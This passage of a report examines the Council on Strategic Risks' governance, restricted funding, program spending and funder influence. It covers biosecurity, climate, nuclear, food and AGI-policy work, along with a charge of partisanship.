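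The council is thus partly a CSR program, so Goodman has a role in both governing and managing CSR's work. As its secretary general, she helps set an agenda that a secretariat under Sikorsky carries out. As CSR's chair, she leads the board that oversees the chief executive, who is responsible for the climate center's staff. Her IMCCS biography also describes her as a senior strategist at the center and a member of its advisory board. A chief executive might find it awkward to cut the budget of a project that the chair helps to lead. The other directors can guard against that by deciding such questions without her.

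IMCCS lists CSR as one of its institutional donors, along with the David Rockefeller Fund and the government of Luxembourg. CSR reported making no grants to other organizations in 2023, so its support that year was probably staff time and expenses. Since CSR received no government grants that year, any money from Luxembourg probably went to one of the European partners.

A director may also have a stake in the policies that CSR studies, a conflict that Schedule L would not reveal. Goodman's biography lists a seat on the board of Lightbridge, a nuclear fuel technology company, and Poneman used to run Centrus. CSR has taken MacArthur Foundation money for work on US leadership in nuclear energy safety and security. There is no evidence that either director shaped that work to benefit a company, but a director should disclose this kind of interest to the rest of the board, even when no money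 passes between CSR and the company.

### Written policies

In Part VI of Form 990, a nonprofit reports whether it has a written conflict-of-interest policy, whether directors must disclose their interests each year, and whether it has a policy to protect whistleblowers. It also reports how many of its voting directors are independent. A director with a transaction reportable on Schedule L generally does not count as independent, which is one reason the flags from 2018 to 2020 matter.

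Good practice is for directors with no personal interest in the chief executive's pay to compare it with pay at similar organizations, approve it, and record their reasons at the time. If a charity does all three, the IRS must presume that the pay is reasonable unless it has evidence to the contrary. This protection would be particularly useful for a raise as large as the one in 2023.

Federal tax law does not require a charity to adopt most of these policies, and a "yes" on the form does not prove that the board follows them. ProPublica, Intellispect and Lucido publish extracts of CSR's returns that leave out its answers to Part VI, so the extracts do not show whether CSR has a conflict-of-interest or whistleblower policy, or how its board set Parthemore's pay. Those answers are in the full returns, which anyone can request from CSR.

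## How funding shapes CSR's programs

At the end of 2023, donors had restricted $3,999,402 of CSR's $4,066,503 in net assets, according to the balance sheet that Intellispect reproduces. Management could spend only the remaining $67,101 freely. That would have covered about five days of CSR's spending at that year's rate, or one employee's pay at its average salary for roughly seven months.

CSR held nearly $3 million in cash and $1.5 million in investments, but donors had restricted almost all of it to specific purposes. If a climate grant ended while a biosecurity grant still had money in it, the chief executive could not use the biosecurity money to keep the climate staff. She would have to find a new donor, ask the biosecurity funder to change its terms, or lay off staff. Nonprofits often aim to keep at least three months of spending in reserve, which for CSR would have been about $1.3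 million.

Some grants restrict CSR much more than others. A grant for "biosecurity fellowships and policy work" lets CSR choose the fellows, topics and advisers, while a grant for a trip to The Hague pays for little else. Few of the smaller grants were unrestricted. Of the $2.4 million in grants that Grantable lists, only $42,900, less than 2%, was clearly labeled for CSR to use as it chose. Two Environmental Defense Fund payments totaling $165,000 have no stated purpose and may also have been flexible.

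The general operations money in Open Philanthropy's November 2024 grant could matter more than its size suggests. If only a tenth of the $6.53 million were for general operations, CSR would have $653,000 over three years, nearly ten times its unrestricted balance at the end of 2023. It could use that money to cover a gap between grants or start a project no funder had asked for. The money would still come from the same funder, however, so CSR would have more freedom during the grant but would depend just as much on its renewal.

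CSR spent $5.4 million in 2024 and ended the year with net assets of $5.1 million, according to Impala, which does not separate restricted from unrestricted money. The balance sheet in CSR's full 2024 return does, but no copy of that page was found. Accountants normally treat support promised for future years as restricted until those years begin, even if the recipient can then spend it on anything. The balance sheet could therefore list some of the general operations money as restricted at the end of 2024.

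### Spending by program

Charities describe their three largest programs in Part III of Form 990 and report what they spent on each. Figures for every year would show whether each institute grew after its funders' money arrived. The only amounts found are for 2018, in Impala's copy of that year's program entries.

| Institute | Spending in 2018 | Share of program spending |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Climate and Security | $241,600 | 77% |
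| Converging Risks Lab | $52,100 | 17% |
| Center on Strategic Weapons (later the Nolan Center) | $19,700 | 6% |

CSR was then mainly a climate organization with a very small weapons program. The weapons center's spending was close to the $18,592 that MacArthur gave that year for the trip to The Hague. If CSR charged the trip to the center in 2018, that grant paid for nearly all of the center's work.

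Intellispect's extract of the 2023 return includes the program descriptions but not the amounts. The descriptions are almost word for word those of 2018 and don't mention fellowships or ecological security, although by then Open Philanthropy had awarded CSR about $5.7 million for biosecurity alone. A reader relying on them would conclude that CSR's direction had hardly changed.

ProPublica's payroll figures for staff other than top executives give a rough indication of when CSR grew, but they cover all three institutes together, so they don't show which ones grew.

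| Year | Pay for other staff | Main grants that began that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $0 | Climate and nuclear working group (MacArthur) |
| 2019 | $0 | None found |
| 2020 | $296,426 | Biological weapons (Open Philanthropy); arms control (Carnegie) |
| 2021 | $1,026,247 | Nuclear energy (MacArthur); ecological security (V. Kann Rasmussen) |
| 2022 | $1,936,837 | Biosecurity fellowships and policy (Open Philanthropy) |
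| 2023 | $3,160,331 | Biosecurity fellowships (Open Philanthropy) |

CSR first reported pay for other staff in the year of Open Philanthropy's first grants. After that, the link between grants and staff pay is harder to trace because funders in several fields were giving money at the same time. The large rise in 2021 came during Open Philanthropy's second grant, but also when the ecology and nuclear energy grants began.

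### Biosecurity

A funder can create a program, enlarge an existing one, or choose a group that already shares its aims. If the funder created the program, there should be little sign of it before the grant. If the funder enlarged it, the work should have begun before the grant and grown afterwards. If the funder mainly chose a like-minded group, that group should already have had the relevant people and goals. More than one of these can be true of the same grant. Grant descriptions are limited evidence because they state what the money was for but rarely who had the idea.

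Biosecurity is the strongest evidence that a funder created something new at CSR. Open Philanthropy's first grant, in March 2020, was $410,000, more than two-thirds of CSR's total spending in 2019. It paid for fellows and workshops. The second grant added what Open Philanthropy called "a new policy program", and the latest added support for general operations.

Open Philanthropy also changed how it titled the grants in its database, from "Biological Weapons Prevention" for both 2020 grants to "Biosecurity" for all the later ones. "Biosecurity" is a broader term that usually also covers natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents. The change may reflect broader work at CSR or only a new label.

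CSR had expertise in biological weapons before Open Philanthropy funded it. Its weapons center already existed, and the center's stated mission in 2018 included biological weapons. The center's director, Christine Parthemore, knew the field from her Pentagon work and became CSR's chief executive two months before the first grant. Open Philanthropy probably chose CSR for that expertise and then paid for a program that CSR could not have afforded on its own.

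CSR's later hires fit this account. In October 2024 the Nolan Center took on Christopher East and Kyle Wilgus, according to the Center for Climate and Security's *CSR Announces New Staff* (2024). East came to lead CSR's international biosecurity work from the UK Cabinet Office, where he had been chief of staff for biological security and responsible for developing Britain's 2023 biological security strategy. Wilgus, who had been a legislative research fellow at the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, was to analyze biological threats and follow policy. Another senior fellow at the center, Daniel Regan, is a biomedical engineer who specializes in collecting and detecting pathogens, according to Lawfare's *Daniel P. Regan*.

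CSR announced the hiring of East and Wilgus a month before the date of the $6.53 million grant, at about the time the 2022 grant's two-year term ended. It may have hired them with money left from earlier grants, or because it expected the new one.

In 2023 CSR also paid Robert Kadlec $106,000 for biosecurity advice, according to Intellispect's list of contractors. A biosecurity grant probably covered this, because donors had restricted nearly all of CSR's money. Open Philanthropy is the only large biosecurity funder on record for that year, and the payment equals about 7% of the yearly average of its 2022 grant. CSR paid a larger sum, $124,700, to Conger Strategies & Solutions for advice on climate and security.

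### Climate, nuclear security and food

The project on climate and nuclear risks began outside CSR. The MacArthur Foundation first funded it at the Sustainable Markets Foundation, where the project set up the Working Group on Climate, Nuclear, and Security Affairs. The group looked for trends that connect the two fields and made recommendations to policymakers in both. In 2018 MacArthur gave CSR $380,000 to continue the project.

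The reason for the move is not on record, but the timing suggests it was CSR's tax exemption, which began in March 2018. Before then, a project connected to CSR's founders would normally have needed an established charity to receive its grants, and the Sustainable Markets Foundation may have been that charity. Once CSR was exempt, the project and its funder could move there together.

MacArthur helped to create the working group, but not in response to CSR's work as an organization. Its grant then gave the new Converging Risks Lab a subject to work on and an average of about $163,000 a year, three times what the lab spent in 2018. CSR's 2023 tax return still named the climate and nuclear project as the lab's only current project, although MacArthur's database lists no grant to CSR after 2021.

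For Carnegie's 2025 grant on nuclear weapons in space, the funders set the general field in their call for proposals, and CSR and its partners proposed the meetings on verification.

CSR launched its food security program, Feeding Resilience, two years before the $1 million Gates grant, the largest known. It had also hired researchers for the subject before the grant. Patricia Parera joined to lead research on climate change and food security, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. Noah Fritzhand came from the Stimson Center in October 2024 to study climate, food and conflict. The grant enlarged the existing program, though its focus on Africa may have changed which countries the staff study.

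When donors restrict their grants, CSR's leaders can reorganize the staff more easily than they can change what the staff work on. A grant for ecological security normally has to pay for work on ecological security, but it need not fix which of CSR's institutes does the work. HSToday reported one such reorganization, in which Andrea Rezzonico moved from deputy director of the Converging Risks Lab to lead ecological security at the Center for Climate and Security, and Yong-Bee Lim moved from the Nolan Center to take her old position.

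### Artificial intelligence

CSR's main known AI program is the AGI and National Security Convergence Project, which the Converging Risks Lab runs with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. The project aims to prepare national security officials for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work. The lab contributes its experience training officials through exercises, and the institute contributes its work educating policymakers about AGI, according to CSR's call for applications, which the careers site MyCVCreator reposted as *AI & National Security Convergence Fellowship*.

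The project's fellowship was for US citizens in mid-career, loosely defined as ten or more years of experience. Fellows could come from defense, diplomacy, law, science or government and did not need to be AI specialists. CSR scheduled the program from November 2025 to July 2026. It had six 90-minute classes, three of them online, with scenario exercises before them in November and after them in May. The program was to end with a day of matrix games, a type of war game in which players propose actions and argue over whether they would succeed. The games were to cover crises involving superintelligence and the military use of AI.

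It is unclear whether the Future of Life Institute paid for any of this. CSR's call describes the institute as a partner and does not name a funder. The institute's *2025 Grants* lists only some of its awards for that year, so CSR's absence from the list would not rule out funding.

The institute does pay for similar work. It gave the Federation of American Scientists, another Washington organization, $1.5 million for an 18-month project on AI and global risks, including nuclear weapons and biosecurity, according to *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024). Hamza Chaudhry, the institute's lead on AI and national security, also leads its grantmaking in that field, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Hamza Chaudhry*. CSR had almost no spare money at the end of 2023. If its finances had not changed much by 2025, it would have needed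 either a donor for the project or some of Open Philanthropy's general operations money. The institute is the most obvious candidate, but this is a guess based on circumstantial evidence.

The partnership probably influenced the choice of subject more than the method, because the lab already specialized in training through scenarios, while the institute specializes in AGI.

At least one other person at CSR works on AI. Kevin Cutright, a retired Army lieutenant colonel who taught philosophy at West Point, studies how generative AI can help or harm thinking in national security work. He argues that AI should usually support human judgment rather than replace it. He is also a 2026 senior fellow of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, according to its *2026 AI Policy Fellows*. If IAPS pays him directly, it is supporting CSR's AI work without a grant that would appear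 in CSR's revenue.

### The charge of partisanship

InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups and their donors, has questioned whether the Center for Climate and Security is as nonpartisan as it claims. It says the center promotes a "left-leaning position on global warming". It also points to substantial funding from three foundations it considers left of center (Mertz Gilmore, Compton and the David Rockefeller Fund) and to senior officials who had worked for Democratic presidents.

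InfluenceWatch has its own political standpoint. The Capital Research Center, a conservative organization, runs it. InfluenceWatch's profile of the center describes investigations of the Ford Foundation, left-wing organizations and a voter registration group that it linked to the Democratic Party.

The claim about funding is weaker than the one about staff, and the profile has little information about who funds CSR now. InfluenceWatch gives no amounts, and the access dates it gives for its sources are from January 2020, before Open Philanthropy's first grant and most of CSR's growth. Grantable's list for 2020 to 2025 includes none of the three foundations, although the David Rockefeller Fund has supported the military council that the climate center helps to run.

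CSR describes itself as nonpartisan in its tax return, and InfluenceWatch does not accuse it of breaking the ban on campaigning for candidates. A charity can argue for climate policies that Democrats favor without breaking that ban. InfluenceWatch also quotes John Conger, then the center's director, sharply criticizing the Trump administration's "anti-climate posture", but his remark was about policy and was not campaigning.

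If nonpartisan means drawing people from both parties, CSR's record is mixed. Several of its best-known directors held senior posts under Democratic presidents, including Sherri Goodman under Bill Clinton and Daniel Poneman under Barack Obama. Its chief executive, Mallory Stewart, served under Joe Biden. Retired officers have also sat on the board, but their ranks don't indicate their politics.

Kadlec is the clearest example from the other side. He was assistant secretary for preparedness and response at the Department of Health and Human Services from 2017 to 2021, during Donald Trump's first term, according to Texas Biomed. By March 2026 he was back under Trump as an assistant secretary at the Pentagon responsible for nuclear deterrence and for chemical and biological defense, according to Tune's *Dr. Robert Kadlec Unveils National Biodeterrence Efforts at DTRA-NDU Report Rollout* (2026).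 CSR paid him for advice between those two jobs. But he worked on biosecurity, so his role does little to answer a criticism of the climate center.

### Subjects and conclusions

There is strong evidence that funders influence which subjects get staff. Donors restricted 98% of CSR's net assets in 2023, most of the known grants are for a specific subject, and Open Philanthropy wrote that its money would start a policy program. CSR can propose ideas to funders, but it can't employ many people for long on a subject that nobody will fund.

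There is much less evidence that funders change what CSR's experts conclude. The closest example is MacArthur's 2018 travel grant, which was meant to strengthen the case against nuclear-armed cruise missiles, and so supported one side of a policy argument rather than an open inquiry. But CSR's experts may well have opposed these weapons before they applied, in which case the money gave them a larger audience without changing their minds.

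In September 2019 the Center for Climate and Security and George Washington University published the *Climate Security Plan for America*, which called for a White House office on climate security. The Henry M. Jackson Endowment's recorded $50,000 grant for "advancing" such a plan came in 2020, too late to shape the original recommendations, though it could have helped promote them.

Funders can also affect conclusions without requesting changes, by funding only people whose views they like. Over several years this could narrow the range of opinion inside CSR, even if every expert wrote honestly. Grant agreements would show whether any funder had the right to review drafts or approve publications, but none of CSR's agreements turned up, and neither did any example of CSR altering a finding at a funder's request.
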